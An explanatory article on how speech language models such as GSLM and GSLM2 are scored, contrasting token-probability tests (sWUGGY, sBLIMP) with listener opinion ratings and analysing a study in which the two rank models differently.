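# When automatic language-model scores and human listeners disagree about synthetic speech

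## Speech language models and the two ways of scoring them

A speech language model continues speech, much as a text language model extends a written prompt. Given a few seconds of someone reading aloud, it produces several more seconds of speech. It does this by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of speech from the pieces before it, which it learns to do from thousands of hours of recordings.

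Researchers score speech language models in two main ways. One is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to prepared recordings, for example to check whether a real word gets a higher probability than an invented one. The other is to have the model generate speech and pay people to rate it. Probability tests are cheap, fast and repeatable. Listening tests take longer and their results vary more, but they evaluate the speech that a user would hear. The two kinds of score can rank the same systems differently.

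An easier way to build a machine that talks is to transcribe the speaker, give the transcript to a text model, and read the reply out with a speech synthesiser. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models*, list three drawbacks of this approach: the transcript drops tone of voice, the chain of three systems adds delay, and errors build up from stage to stage. Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022), in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, had another reason to model speech directly. Most of the world's languages have little written text to train on, and children learn to talk years before they can read, so it must be possible to learn a language from sound alone.

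### From a recording to tokens and back

Lakhotia and colleagues built a generative spoken language modeling (GSLM) system, and a lot of later work follows its design. They trained its three parts separately.

A *tokenizer* turns the recording into a string of discrete codes, called speech tokens. In one version of GSLM, HuBERT, a neural network trained to fill in masked stretches of audio, converts every 20 milliseconds of sound into a list of 768 numbers. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts these lists into a fixed set of numbered groups, and each list's group number becomes its token. Lakhotia and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 groups. Each second of speech becomes 50 tokens, many of them repeats, because a vowel or a silence lasts longer than 20 milliseconds. The researchers deleted consecutive repeats, so that 17 17 17 4 4 became 17 4, and found that the next stage worked better.

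That next stage is an *autoregressive model*, meaning one that predicts each token from all the tokens before it. If the tokens are z₁, z₂, …, z_T, the probability of the whole string is a product:

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × … × p(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1})

The same network can score an existing recording, by computing the probability of its tokens, and generate new speech from a prompt. To generate speech, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats.

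A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.3, one version of GSLM got stuck repeating "the property", and at 1.5 it produced babble. Temperature greatly affects what listeners hear, but it has no effect on the probability tests described below, because they don't draw tokens.

Finally, a *decoder* turns the tokens back into audio. GSLM used a modified text-to-speech system that took tokens instead of letters. If repeated tokens were removed earlier, the system also has to restore the lost timing. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate small network to predict how long each token should last, and then a vocoder, a network that produces the waveform. The decoder has to get anything the tokens leave out, such as the speaker's voice, from another source or make it up.

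What the tokens leave out depends on how the tokenizer learned. Researchers call HuBERT-style tokens *semantic*, a slightly misleading name because they mostly carry phonetic content, meaning which speech sounds occur and in which order. *Acoustic* tokens come from neural audio codecs, compression systems such as EnCodec that learn to rebuild the waveform as faithfully as possible, and they also carry the voice, the room and the background hiss. Some designs mix the two. In SpeechTokenizer, one layer of codes imitates HuBERT and further layers hold the remaining detail.

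Chen, Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models*, measured some of the loss by training classifiers to recover facts about a recording from its semantic tokens alone. The classifiers picked the right emotional style from five options 57% of the time and the right speaker from 110 options 7% of the time. With an embedding designed to hold speaker information, speaker accuracy was 94%. Both results from the tokens are well above chance, so the tokens keep some information about the speaker's manner, but they lose most of the information about who is speaking.

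Chen and colleagues also rebuilt recordings from their tokens and had a speech recogniser transcribe the result. The recogniser got 2.35% of characters wrong on the original recordings and 10.19% on speech rebuilt from semantic tokens. Adding four levels of acoustic tokens reduced the character error to 3.73% and cut the error in the pitch contour by about two thirds. Pitch is a large part of prosody, which is the timing, melody, loudness and phrasing of speech as distinct from its words, so a model given only semantic tokens has little information about prosody to learn from.

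Acoustic tokens make language modeling harder because the model has to predict everything they contain, including recording noise. Predicting that noise uses capacity and doesn't help with grammar. Lakhotia and colleagues found that using more clusters reliably made the rebuilt speech clearer, but the encodings with the most information per second did not always give the best language models. Different systems balance clear speech against language modeling in different ways.

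### The paired tests, sWUGGY and sBLIMP

Researchers usually grade text language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text. Perplexity is not a fair way to compare speech models that use different sets of tokens. A model that guesses blindly among 50 tokens gives each a probability of 1/50, and one that guesses blindly among 200 gives each 1/200, so their perplexities differ by a factor of four even though neither has learned anything about English. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, rejected perplexity for this reason and scored models on pairs of recordings instead. Each model assigns a probability to both recordings, and the score depends only on which probability is higher. This gives an accuracy that researchers can compare across models with different tokens.

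sWUGGY is the vocabulary test. Each pair holds a real word and a made-up one, such as "brick" and "blick". The made-up words come from Wuggy, a program that generates nonwords with the same syllable structure as a given word and with legal English sound sequences. Nguyen and colleagues then chose among the candidates so that simple counts of phonemes, and of pairs of adjacent phonemes, would favour the real word only about half the time. A model that has merely learned which sounds are common in English should therefore get nowhere. They also checked the spelling and pronunciation of each item against each other automatically, to weed out nonwords that a synthesiser would mangle.

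The test set has 20,000 pairs, with 5,000 more for development. All the real words in it occur in LibriSpeech, a 960-hour corpus of English audiobooks that many of these systems train on. A second set of the same size uses real words that do not occur in LibriSpeech.

sBLIMP is the grammar test, an adaptation of a written benchmark called BLiMP. A pair here is a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one. Chen and colleagues give the example "the dogs sleep" and "the dog sleep", where the entire audible difference is one z sound. The sentences come from hand-written templates covering 63 grammatical patterns, with 63,000 pairs for testing and 6,300 for development. Nguyen and colleagues dropped five of the original patterns and altered the grammar for nine others, so that the sentences would have a suitable intonation when spoken, and they took out homophones and compound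 words.

Nobody recorded any of this. Google's text-to-speech service produced the audio for both tests, in four voices, two male and two female.

To score a pair, current practice is to take the logarithm of the probability of each token and average over the tokens in the recording. The model is right if the real word, or the grammatical sentence, has the higher average. Here is one pair with invented numbers (a real recording would run to more tokens):

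| Recording | Probability of each token | Sum of natural logs | Tokens | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | 0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.50 | −5.30 | 5 | −1.06 |
| "blick" | 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.50 | −8.29 | 6 | −1.38 |

Since −1.06 is higher than −1.38, the model gets this pair right. It would get exactly the same credit for winning by a hair.

Choosing to average the log-probabilities rather than sum them can change the result. Suppose "blick" had come out as six tokens with a probability of 0.36 each. Its sum of −6.13 would be lower than that of "brick", but its mean of −1.02 would be higher, so the model would be right by the sum but wrong by the mean. The original benchmark did not specify which to use and accepted any number a model could assign to a recording. Chen and colleagues and Higuchi and colleagues both use the mean for ordinary single-stream models,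 which keeps longer recordings from scoring lower just because of their length.

Random guessing would score 50% on either test. With 20,000 pairs, chance would rarely move that score by more than 0.7 points, so even small differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance. Those differences may not reflect anything a listener cares about, though. The model produces no speech in either test. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) sorts speech evaluations by what a model must be able to do to take them. These tests require only that it assign probabilities to sequences, so a system with no decoder can have an excellent sWUGGY score.

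### Ratings by listeners

The other kind of score requires the model to produce sound. The standard measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of people's ratings of samples on a scale from 1 to 5. Speech continuations have two versions of this score, M-MOS for meaningfulness and N-MOS for naturalness.

Chen and colleagues, for example, took 100 utterances from LibriSpeech, kept the first three seconds of each, and had every model continue the same openings for ten seconds. Software trimmed silence and other non-speech from the end. Seven paid English speakers, recruited online, then rated each sample. For naturalness, they judged "how natural (i.e., human-like) it sounds". For meaningfulness, they rated how well the grammar and content conveyed meaningful information, with the instruction, "Focus on evaluating the grammar and the content, not the naturalness or quality".

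Lakhotia and colleagues did not make such a clean division in the GSLM study, which used the meaningfulness score before Chen and colleagues did. They asked raters to judge how natural a sample was, considering both grammar and meaning, so scores with the same name can come from different questions.

Papers usually print a MOS with a 95% confidence interval, as in 3.24 ± 0.09. The raters in any study are a sample, and so are the prompts; another sample would have given a somewhat different average. The interval expresses how different. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the average that an unlimited supply of ratings would give. The simplest formula is

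mean ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is their number. With 700 ratings, an interval of ±0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2, meaning that individual ratings commonly sit a full point or more from the average. For the difference between two systems, the uncertainties combine. If each has an interval of ±0.09, their averages need to be about 0.13 apart before chance stops being a comfortable explanation.

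That formula treats every rating as independent, so it can understate the uncertainty. People who hear the same garbled sample tend to agree, and a harsh rater lowers the score of every sample they rate. Lakhotia and colleagues collected at least 15 ratings for each of 100 samples and still reported intervals averaging ±0.61 for prompted speech. Fifteen hundred independent ratings on a five-point scale could not produce an interval nearly that wide, so their calculation must have included another source of uncertainty or used far fewer ratings. An interval also covers only sampling error. If raters misunderstood the question, adding more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the mistake.

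Automatic speech recognition (ASR) perplexity is a cheaper way to grade generated speech because it doesn't require human listeners. An ASR system transcribes the model's speech, and a text language model scores how improbable the transcript is. Lower scores are better.

### Where the paired tests stand in late 2026

The early results were modest. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first open competition to use the tests. Four groups entered eight systems, all with small computing budgets. The best accuracy was 65% on sWUGGY and 54% on sBLIMP, the latter barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

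Some of that was due to the difficulty of the grammar test itself. Nguyen and colleagues trained a text-style model on correct phonetic transcripts of LibriSpeech, so it didn't have to recognize sounds from audio. It reached 98% on the vocabulary test but only 67% on grammar. RoBERTa, a text model with about 3,000 times more training data, got 82% on grammar. Learning syntax takes a lot of language data in addition to the accurate phonetic input needed to learn words.

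GSLM2, which Higuchi and colleagues published in November 2026, has the best current scores among models that learn from speech alone. Its largest version has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 6 million hours of conversational speech. It scores 80.7 on sWUGGY and 72.9 on sBLIMP. In the same table, the original GSLM of 2021, with 100 million parameters and 6,000 hours of training speech, scores 64.8 and 54.2.

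| System | Parameters | Hours of speech | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM (2021) | 100 million | 6,000 | 64.8 | 54.2 |
| GSLM2, audiobooks (2026) | 1.2 billion | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 |
| GSLM2, conversation (2026) | 6.5 billion | 6 million | 80.7 | 72.9 |

The amount of data and the size of the model explain less of this than one might expect. The model in the bottom row is five times as large as the one in the middle row and was trained on a hundred times as much speech, but it scores only 1.4 points higher on vocabulary and 1.1 higher on grammar. (The type of speech also changes, so this is not a clean comparison.) Better tokens made a larger difference. With the same audiobook data and model size, GSLM2 scored 79.3 on vocabulary and 71.8 on grammar, while an older tokenizer from the same line of research gave 73.9 and 62.4. Earlier systems take their tokens from one layer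 of the encoder network, but GSLM2 takes six parallel streams from six layers, on the theory that some layers are better at fine phonetic detail and others at larger patterns. Its grammar score is about the same as the 71.5 of a text model trained on transcripts of the same audiobooks, though the text model is still ahead on vocabulary, with 83.8.

sWUGGY scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers do not all test the same words. Higuchi and colleagues average over words that occur in LibriSpeech and words that do not, while Chen and colleagues, like Lakhotia and colleagues before them, use only words that occur there.

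The other caution concerns which probabilities get scored. GSLM2 has one set of output layers that predicts how each stream changes and a separate set that produces the tokens when the model generates speech. The published accuracies come from the change-predicting layers. Higuchi and colleagues tried both sets on a 300-million-parameter version. The change-predicting layers scored 76.3 on sWUGGY and 67.2 on sBLIMP, while the token-producing layers scored 66.7 and 56.3. They think the likely reason is that the token-producing layers must also predict when a stream stays the same, which dilutes the contrast between the two recordings. This explanation is reasonable, and scoring the changes allows a fairer comparison with older systems that delete repeats. Still, the published accuracies measure what the network has learned through layers it doesn't use to generate speech.

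General-purpose assistants that accept audio can do even better when they hear both recordings and are asked to pick one. Using this method, Higuchi and colleagues got 86.2 on sWUGGY from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 91.0 on sBLIMP from OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. These systems don't reveal the probabilities they assign to speech, so they can't be scored by mean log-probability. Their scores also reflect training on vast amounts of text and the ability to follow instructions. Unusable answers count as wrong, and one version of Google's open Gemma 4 model scored 43.8 on sWUGGY, below the 50 expected from guessing.

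The paired tests do not measure how GSLM2 sounds. Higuchi and colleagues grade its generated speech from transcripts, and their main measures include no listener ratings. One limitation they list is that the model does not explicitly preserve prosody.

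## A controlled comparison in which the rankings differ

To find out whether probability tests and listeners rank speech models differently, we need both kinds of score for the same models, which should ideally differ in only one component. Chen and colleagues ran a comparison much like this for a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper about a model they had designed to sound more natural. Listeners found its speech more natural and more meaningful than that of the plain token model it builds on, but the plain model scored better on both sWUGGY and sBLIMP.

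### Four models around one transformer

All four models use the same HuBERT tokens, from 200 clusters, and the same 16-layer transformer, the kind of neural network behind most text language models. Each complete system has about 220 million parameters. The training data was Libri-light, which contains 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, and training took about 14 days on two graphics processors.

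The models differ in what the transformer reads and predicts at each time step. One handles only semantic tokens. Another also receives the pitch of the voice from an existing pitch tracker and predicts the next pitch value along with the next token. A third adds four levels of acoustic tokens, which it predicts one at a time after choosing the semantic token. The new design adds four numbers per time step that the system learns to extract from recordings by itself.

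The system learns what those four numbers represent during training. An encoder network reads the recording's mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time, and turns each time step into four numbers. A decoder network then rebuilds the spectrogram from the numbers and the tokens together. Because the tokens already indicate roughly which speech sound to make, the encoder does best by using the four numbers for information the tokens lack. This type of system, which learns to compress data into a small, slightly noisy representation and reconstruct it, is called a *variational autoencoder*.

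Chen and colleagues added a second demand. The transformer has to predict the next four numbers from the past, and training adjusts the encoder as well as the transformer when the prediction is poor. Background hiss is unpredictable, so encoding it costs a lot. The fall in pitch over a sentence is fairly predictable, so it costs less. Training maximises

R − β × (C + γ × D)

where R measures how well the decoder rebuilds the recording, C is the transformer's error in predicting the next learned features, and D is its error in predicting the next token. The weight β sets how much prediction matters compared with rebuilding. A high β gives simple features that the transformer can predict, and a low β lets the features hold more detail. The weight γ sets how much the tokens matter compared with the features. The main model has β at 0.04 and γ at 0.5.

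Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off that β controls on smaller models, which no listeners rated. Raising β from 0.03 to 0.05 increased sWUGGY from 65.56 to 66.46 but worsened the character error rate on reconstructed speech from 5.06% to 5.45%. Their text describes the sWUGGY trend backwards, but their table and reasoning agree.

The learned features do hold information about how someone is speaking. A classifier that saw only the features picked the right emotional style 92% of the time, compared with 57% from tokens. For speaker identity the figures were 63% and 7%. Rebuilding real recordings from each representation gives a similar picture:

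| What the decoder receives | Pitch error | Spectral distortion | Characters wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 43.90 | 7.55 | 10.19 |
| Tokens and pitch | 25.46 | 6.90 | 6.59 |
| Tokens and learned features | 16.56 | 5.43 | 4.35 |
| Tokens and acoustic tokens | 15.05 | 2.58 | 3.73 |

The comparison is well controlled, but not perfectly. Three of the models share a decoder design, a diffusion network that refines random noise into a spectrogram, while the acoustic-token model uses its own codec's decoder. The decoder inputs also differ among those three. With tokens only, the decoder has to generate the prosody without guidance, whereas learned features guide it. Listeners hear the combined output of the transformer and decoder, but sWUGGY and sBLIMP test only the transformer, so a difference in ratings could come from the decoder.

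### The scores

Seven people rated each continuation of the same 100 openings, which the models generated at a temperature of 0.85. The scale for meaningfulness ran from "Very Poor" to "Excellent" and the one for naturalness from "Very unnatural" to "Very natural". These are the full results:

| Model | Parameters | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | M-MOS | N-MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | – | – | – | 3.94 ± 0.08 | 3.89 ± 0.09 |
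| Tokens only | 219 million | 61.75 | 58.31 | 3.24 ± 0.09 | 3.19 ± 0.11 |
| Tokens and pitch | 219 million | 60.75 | 56.92 | 3.29 ± 0.09 | 3.08 ± 0.10 |
| Tokens and acoustic tokens | 226 million | 56.23 | 52.03 | 2.75 ± 0.09 | 3.03 ± 0.10 |
| Tokens and learned features | 221 million | 60.48 | 56.56 | 3.45 ± 0.09 | 3.60 ± 0.10 |

Recordings of people reading books scored below 4 out of 5, so the usable part of the scale is narrower than it looks. The token-only model scored 0.70 below these recordings for both meaningfulness and naturalness. Adding learned features closed about 30% of that gap for meaningfulness and almost 60% for naturalness.

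The token-only model ranks first of four on the automatic tests, and the learned-feature model ranks third. Chen and colleagues expected such a drop because the extra prediction takes up capacity in a transformer of fixed size.

The acoustic-token model scores lowest on every automatic and human measure, even though its representation reconstructs real recordings best. Its sWUGGY score is 4.25 points below the next model's, and listeners also found its content much less meaningful. The automatic and human rankings differ only among the other three models, whose sWUGGY scores are all within 1.3 points of each other.

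Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. It takes each model's rank on the two scores, squares the difference d, and adds up:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Between sWUGGY and M-MOS, the token-only model moves down two places, the learned-feature model moves up two, and the other two stay in place. That gives Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Between sWUGGY and N-MOS, Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.4. As printed in the table, the sBLIMP ranking is the same as the sWUGGY ranking, so its correlations with M-MOS and N-MOS are also the same.

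With only four models, these correlations are very weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly about 4% of the time by chance. Leaving out the acoustic-token model changes the correlation of sWUGGY with M-MOS from 0.2 to −1, because the two measures rank the remaining three models in exactly opposite orders. Keeping all four but using the Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the gaps as well as the order, raises it to 0.88, because one very bad model dominates the calculation. Someone could therefore use this table to argue either that sWUGGY predicts listeners' judgments or that it predicts the reverse. The individual gaps between the models' scores are more informative than the correlations.

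### Which gaps are larger than chance

The most important comparison is between the token-only model and the one with learned features. Each margin below is the 95% uncertainty in the difference between their scores. The rating margins combine the published intervals, and the others are calculated from the number of test pairs (20,000 for sWUGGY and 63,000 for sBLIMP).

| Score | Learned features minus tokens only | 95% margin |
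|---|---|---|
| sWUGGY | −1.27 | ± 0.96 |
| sBLIMP | −1.75 | ± 0.55 |
| M-MOS | +0.21 | ± 0.13 |
| N-MOS | +0.41 | ± 0.15 |

Taken at face value, every gap is larger than its margin, and the disagreement is real. The margins leave out quite a lot, though.

The interval of ±0.09 is about what the simple formula gives for 700 ratings per model, with no allowance for agreement among the seven people who rated each sample. If m ratings share a sample and have a correlation of r with each other, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With seven ratings and a correlation of 0.2, the margin on the M-MOS gap widens from 0.13 to 0.19, which is still smaller than the gap of 0.21. At a correlation of about 0.29, the margin is as large as the gap. The naturalness gap of 0.41 would exceed its margin even if all seven raters of each sample gave it the same score, which would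 leave in effect only 100 ratings per model and a margin of 0.39.

Every model continued the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would cancel out the differences between easy and hard openings and probably narrow the margin of error. Chen and colleagues do not report one. They call the gain in naturalness significant but name no statistical test. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends tests such as the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of scores, because the step from 2 to 3 on an opinion scale may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5.

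The habits of individual listeners matter too, especially if a few people did most of the rating. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), a listening study of voice control, checks for this by computing one interval from resampling whole requests, each with all its responses, and another from resampling whole listeners. On one question, 70.4% of judgments favoured one system, with an interval from 62.2% to 77.8% by request and from 60.9% to 80.0% by listener. Chen and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so readers cannot tell how much individual habits affected their ratings.

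In a second round of ratings, listeners again scored the model with learned features higher than the one without. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced the HuBERT tokens with tokens from SpeechTokenizer and used that system's own decoder. With the learned features, M-MOS rose from 3.26 to 3.68 and N-MOS from 3.33 to 3.61. Human recordings scored 3.87 on M-MOS and 3.97 on N-MOS, each within 0.1 of the earlier scores of 3.94 and 3.89. Chen and colleagues give no sWUGGY or sBLIMP scores for this pair of models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the automatic scores would again disagree with the listeners.

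The sWUGGY gap is the weakest of the four. Nguyen and colleagues had all four synthetic voices read each test item. If the 20,000 pairs count these readings separately, they contain only 5,000 different word pairs, and in the worst case the margin of error doubles to 1.9 points, which is larger than the gap of 1.27. Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* that a speech model assigns different probabilities to different recordings of the same word, so the choice of voices matters too. But both models were tested on the same items, and items that are hard for one are probably hard for the other, which makes the comparison more precise than the margin of error suggests.

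None of the margins covers variation from the training itself. A neural network starts from random numbers and sees its data in a random order, so training the same design again gives a somewhat different model. Chen and colleagues repeated their small emotion and speaker classifiers 20 times each to report intervals, but they give a single score for each language model, perhaps because each repetition would take two weeks of computing. If scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points, the combined margin on the sWUGGY difference would reach 1.27, the size of the gap. Retraining would also shift the listeners' ratings by an unknown amount, so the ratings, like the sWUGGY scores, are stronger evidence about these particular trained networks than about their designs.

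Design choices can change sWUGGY scores by more than 1.27 points. Chen and colleagues chose 200 clusters because that number gave the best language modeling. Small token-only models scored 67.32 with 200 clusters, compared with 59.63 with 50 and 65.11 with 1,000. This choice tuned the token set to the token-only model's strengths. The team also limited the learned features to four numbers to keep the models close in size, though they had seen better results with more.

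### Did listeners miss the better words?

Chen and colleagues suggested that prosody explained the mismatch. They read transcripts of the generated speech from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and judged the token-only model's transcripts the most meaningful, as its sWUGGY and sBLIMP scores would suggest. When they listened to the audio, they found that the learned-feature model's prosody made its speech much easier to understand, while raters "often needed multiple passes" to follow the token-only model.

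On this account, neither kind of score is wrong. The token-only model produces better wording, but its delivery obscures the words for people, though not for Whisper. M-MOS then measures how much meaning gets across in one hearing, which Chen and colleagues argue is what a spoken assistant needs.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it rests on the researchers' own reading and listening. They report no ratings of the transcripts and do not state how many they read or whether they knew which model each came from. They also do not report how often raters replayed a sample, and they did not have anyone write down what they heard. Their sample page has eight prompts with continuations from three of the models (the acoustic-token model is missing), but eight examples are too few to settle a difference of 0.21 on a five-point scale.

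The claims about meaning also vary in strength. In the paper, Chen and colleagues call the new model's meaningfulness "comparable to or better than baselines", but in their plain-language summary for the conference, they write that listeners found its speech "much more natural and meaningful". If their reading of the transcripts is right, the second phrase describes how listeners perceived the speech, not the words the model produced.

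One rival explanation is that raters couldn't follow the instruction to ignore naturalness. A pleasant, fluent voice may earn a higher mark for grammar even from someone who caught every word of both samples. This predicts the same ratings as the intelligibility account, so the ratings alone can't separate the two. Three fairly cheap experiments could:

- Have people rate the transcripts without any audio. If the token-only model really chooses better words, it should now win.
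- Have people write down what they hear after one playing. If its delivery hides the words, they should make more mistakes with the token-only model.
- Show raters a correct transcript while they listen. If they had simply missed words, most of the gap in M-MOS should disappear. If they were rewarding a pleasant voice, most of it should stay.

Another possible explanation is that the speech sounds themselves are clearer, apart from the prosody. Chen and colleagues rebuilt real recordings, with the same words for every system, and Whisper got less than half as many characters wrong with learned features as with tokens only. So the features restored consonants and vowels as well as melody, or at least made them easier to recognise. This supports the idea that intelligibility matters and weakens the case for prosody as the explanation. It is also slightly at odds with the claim that Whisper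 transcribes token-only speech adequately, since one wrong character in ten is a high error rate.

The pitch model's results count against the simplest explanation based on prosody. Giving the decoder pitch cut the pitch error on rebuilt speech by more than 40%, yet listeners rated the pitch model's continuations no more natural than the token-only model's (3.08 against 3.19, a difference within the margin of error). Chen and colleagues would answer with their argument for learning the features, which is that prosody also includes loudness, timing and more, so pitch alone doesn't capture it. But then the benefit comes from the learned information as a whole, and nobody has shown which part of it improves the ratings.

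In the SpeechTokenizer experiment, the learned features raised N-MOS by less than they did with HuBERT tokens (0.28 versus 0.41) but raised M-MOS by more (0.42 versus 0.21). If better meaning ratings came from more natural delivery, one might expect the larger gain in naturalness to come with the larger gain in meaningfulness, and here it did not. However, two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern, and the decoders differ.

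### When sWUGGY and listeners agree

Chen and colleagues also trained the learned-feature model with larger values of γ, which put more weight on predicting tokens and less on predicting the learned features. Listeners rated these versions too. The first row shows the main model.

| γ | sWUGGY | Pitch error | Characters wrong (%) | M-MOS | N-MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.48 | 16.56 | 4.35 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
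| 1.0 | 59.41 | 17.06 | 4.05 | 3.31 | 3.46 |
| 2.0 | 58.19 | 17.41 | 3.75 | 3.07 | 3.26 |

Here sWUGGY ranks the three versions in the same order as listeners do, on both meaningfulness and naturalness. The character error rate is misleading because it improves steadily as the generated speech gets worse. It measures how well the decoder rebuilds real recordings, but the problem arises when the transformer has to generate new features. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the greater weight on the tokens, which means the transformer is trained less on predicting the features and generates poorer ones.

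The drop in sWUGGY is odd, because a higher γ puts more weight on predicting tokens, and sWUGGY scores exactly those predictions. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the encoder's features contain information about upcoming sounds. The encoder processes the whole recording, and training favors features that help the transformer predict the next token. This information may make a made-up word nearly as easy to predict as a real one, which would shrink the contrast that sWUGGY depends on. Predictions on the test could then improve while the score gets worse.

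In the same results, the disagreement between sWUGGY and M-MOS depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1.0, the learned-feature model's lead over the token-only model in meaningfulness shrinks to 0.07, well within the margin. At γ = 2.0, listeners rate it 0.17 *below* the token-only model, and its sWUGGY score is also lower. It keeps a lead in naturalness at both settings, though at 2.0 the lead is too small to mean much. If Chen and colleagues had chosen γ = 2.0 for their main model, the table of four would have shown learned features lowering both sWUGGY and M-MOS. They list sensitivity to β and γ as a limitation of their method.

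It also makes the comparison slightly unequal. The main model is the best rated of the three versions that listeners heard, while the token-only model had only one version. Picking the best of three versions from noisy ratings tends to overstate its quality a little. On the other hand, 0.5 was the lowest γ tested, and both ratings, sWUGGY and the pitch error were all still improving as γ decreased, so a lower value might have done better.

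Adding the two extra versions to the original four raises sWUGGY's rank correlation with M-MOS from 0.2 to 0.49 and lowers its rank correlation with N-MOS from 0.4 to 0.14. The six are not independent systems, since three are variants of one design. Still, sWUGGY tracks the quality of these variants well but is misleading about the change from one design to another, at least if the gap of 1.27 points is more than noise.

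### Two values for one grammar score

The sBLIMP part of the disagreement may be a misprint. The learned-feature model scores 56.56 on sBLIMP in the main results, but 59.88 in the results for different values of γ. It appears to be the same model in both places, because the sWUGGY score, pitch error and M-MOS are the same. The version of the paper with the conference's proceedings notice still has both numbers.

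There are reasons to believe either 56.56 or 59.88. Chen and colleagues write that every model with added information scored below the token-only model on both tests, which is true only if the 56.56 figure is right. But the other two versions score 59.12 at γ = 1.0 and 58.19 at γ = 2.0, and 59.88 fits that trend. If 56.56 were right, the grammar score would have to rise by more than two and a half points between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.0 and then fall, while sWUGGY fell throughout. A different way of computing the whole column could reconcile the numbers, though the sWUGGY scores show no sign of one. The entry for γ = 2.0 is also a little suspicious, because 58.19 is that model's sWUGGY score too.

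If 59.88 is correct, the learned-feature model has the highest sBLIMP score of the four, 1.57 points above the token-only model. The rank correlation of sBLIMP with M-MOS rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and with N-MOS from 0.4 to 1. The argument that extra information uses up capacity needed for language would no longer hold for grammar in this model. The researchers' reading of the transcripts would also lose some support, since the grammar test would now favour the learned-feature model. The disagreement would then rest only on a vocabulary test, on which the two models differ by 1.27 points.

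## What the token-probability tests measure

Whether a gap of 1.27 points on sWUGGY matters depends on what sWUGGY measures. A model scores higher if it has learned more words, but the score also depends on how researchers calculate the probability, which synthetic voice reads the words, and perhaps on flaws in the synthesised non-words. A bad decoder or a tendency to trail off into silence does not affect the score.

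### Scoring without generating

In the tests, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a finished recording, so the context is always plausible speech. When the model generates speech, it predicts each token from the prompt and its own earlier output, so one badly chosen token creates an unusual context and makes another bad choice more likely.

The test recordings are also short. If each generated token had a 0.5% chance of a mistake that ruins the rest of the speech, a 25-token word would come out intact 88% of the time, but a ten-second continuation of 250 tokens would come out intact only 29% of the time.

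Giving the better of two recordings a higher probability is also much easier than generating a good one. A model could give "brick" ten times the probability of "blick", and so get that pair right, but still generate babble almost every time because nearly all of its probability is on babble.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2025) report a milder real case in *Flow-SLM*. Flow-SLM predicts semantic tokens together with a detailed description of the sound. Its 1-billion-parameter version scores 69.8 on sWUGGY and 60.0 on sBLIMP, slightly ahead of the 69.0 and 58.3 of SpiRit-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text. The researchers then had both models continue 500 LibriSpeech openings and measured ASR perplexity, which is lower (better) when the wording is more probable. Flow-SLM scored 147.5, nearly three times SpiRit-LM's 54.7. Perplexity is an imperfect measure too, since the real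 recordings scored 64.3, worse than SpiRit-LM's speech, but so large a difference could not have been predicted from the paired tests.

Flow-SLM also generated too much silence. Chou and colleagues reduced it by subtracting 10 from the raw score of every silence token, which divides the odds of silence by about 22,000. They did this only during sampling, so it doesn't affect the model's sWUGGY and sBLIMP scores.

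Some high-scoring systems are poorly suited to generating speech. The best baseline that Nguyen and colleagues released with the tests was a BERT network, which learns to fill in hidden stretches of a recording from the context on both sides. It scored 75.5 on sWUGGY, while a left-to-right network a quarter of its size scored 66.2. *AudioLM* (2022) lists the top entries on the tests' leaderboard separately because they use later context, which isn't available when a model generates speech from left to right.

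BERT also has no natural way to compute the probability of a whole recording, so Nguyen and colleagues used a substitute. They hid a stretch of tokens, had the network predict it, then moved along and repeated. Changing the length of the stretch and the size of the step moved one network's sWUGGY score from 59.1 to 72.5. Left-to-right models leave less room for such choices, but a 13-point difference with no change to the network is a good reason not to treat the score as a direct measure of what the network has learned.

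### Prosody and the token probability

The main model in the controlled comparison predicts both the next token and the next set of learned features, so its log-probability for a recording has two parts:

log p(recording) = Σ log p(tokenₜ | past) + Σ log p(featuresₜ | past)

For sWUGGY and sBLIMP, Chen and colleagues count only the first part. They assume the tokens contain everything needed to tell a word from a non-word or a good sentence from a bad one. They also found including the second part slightly lowered the score, though they don't report by how much.

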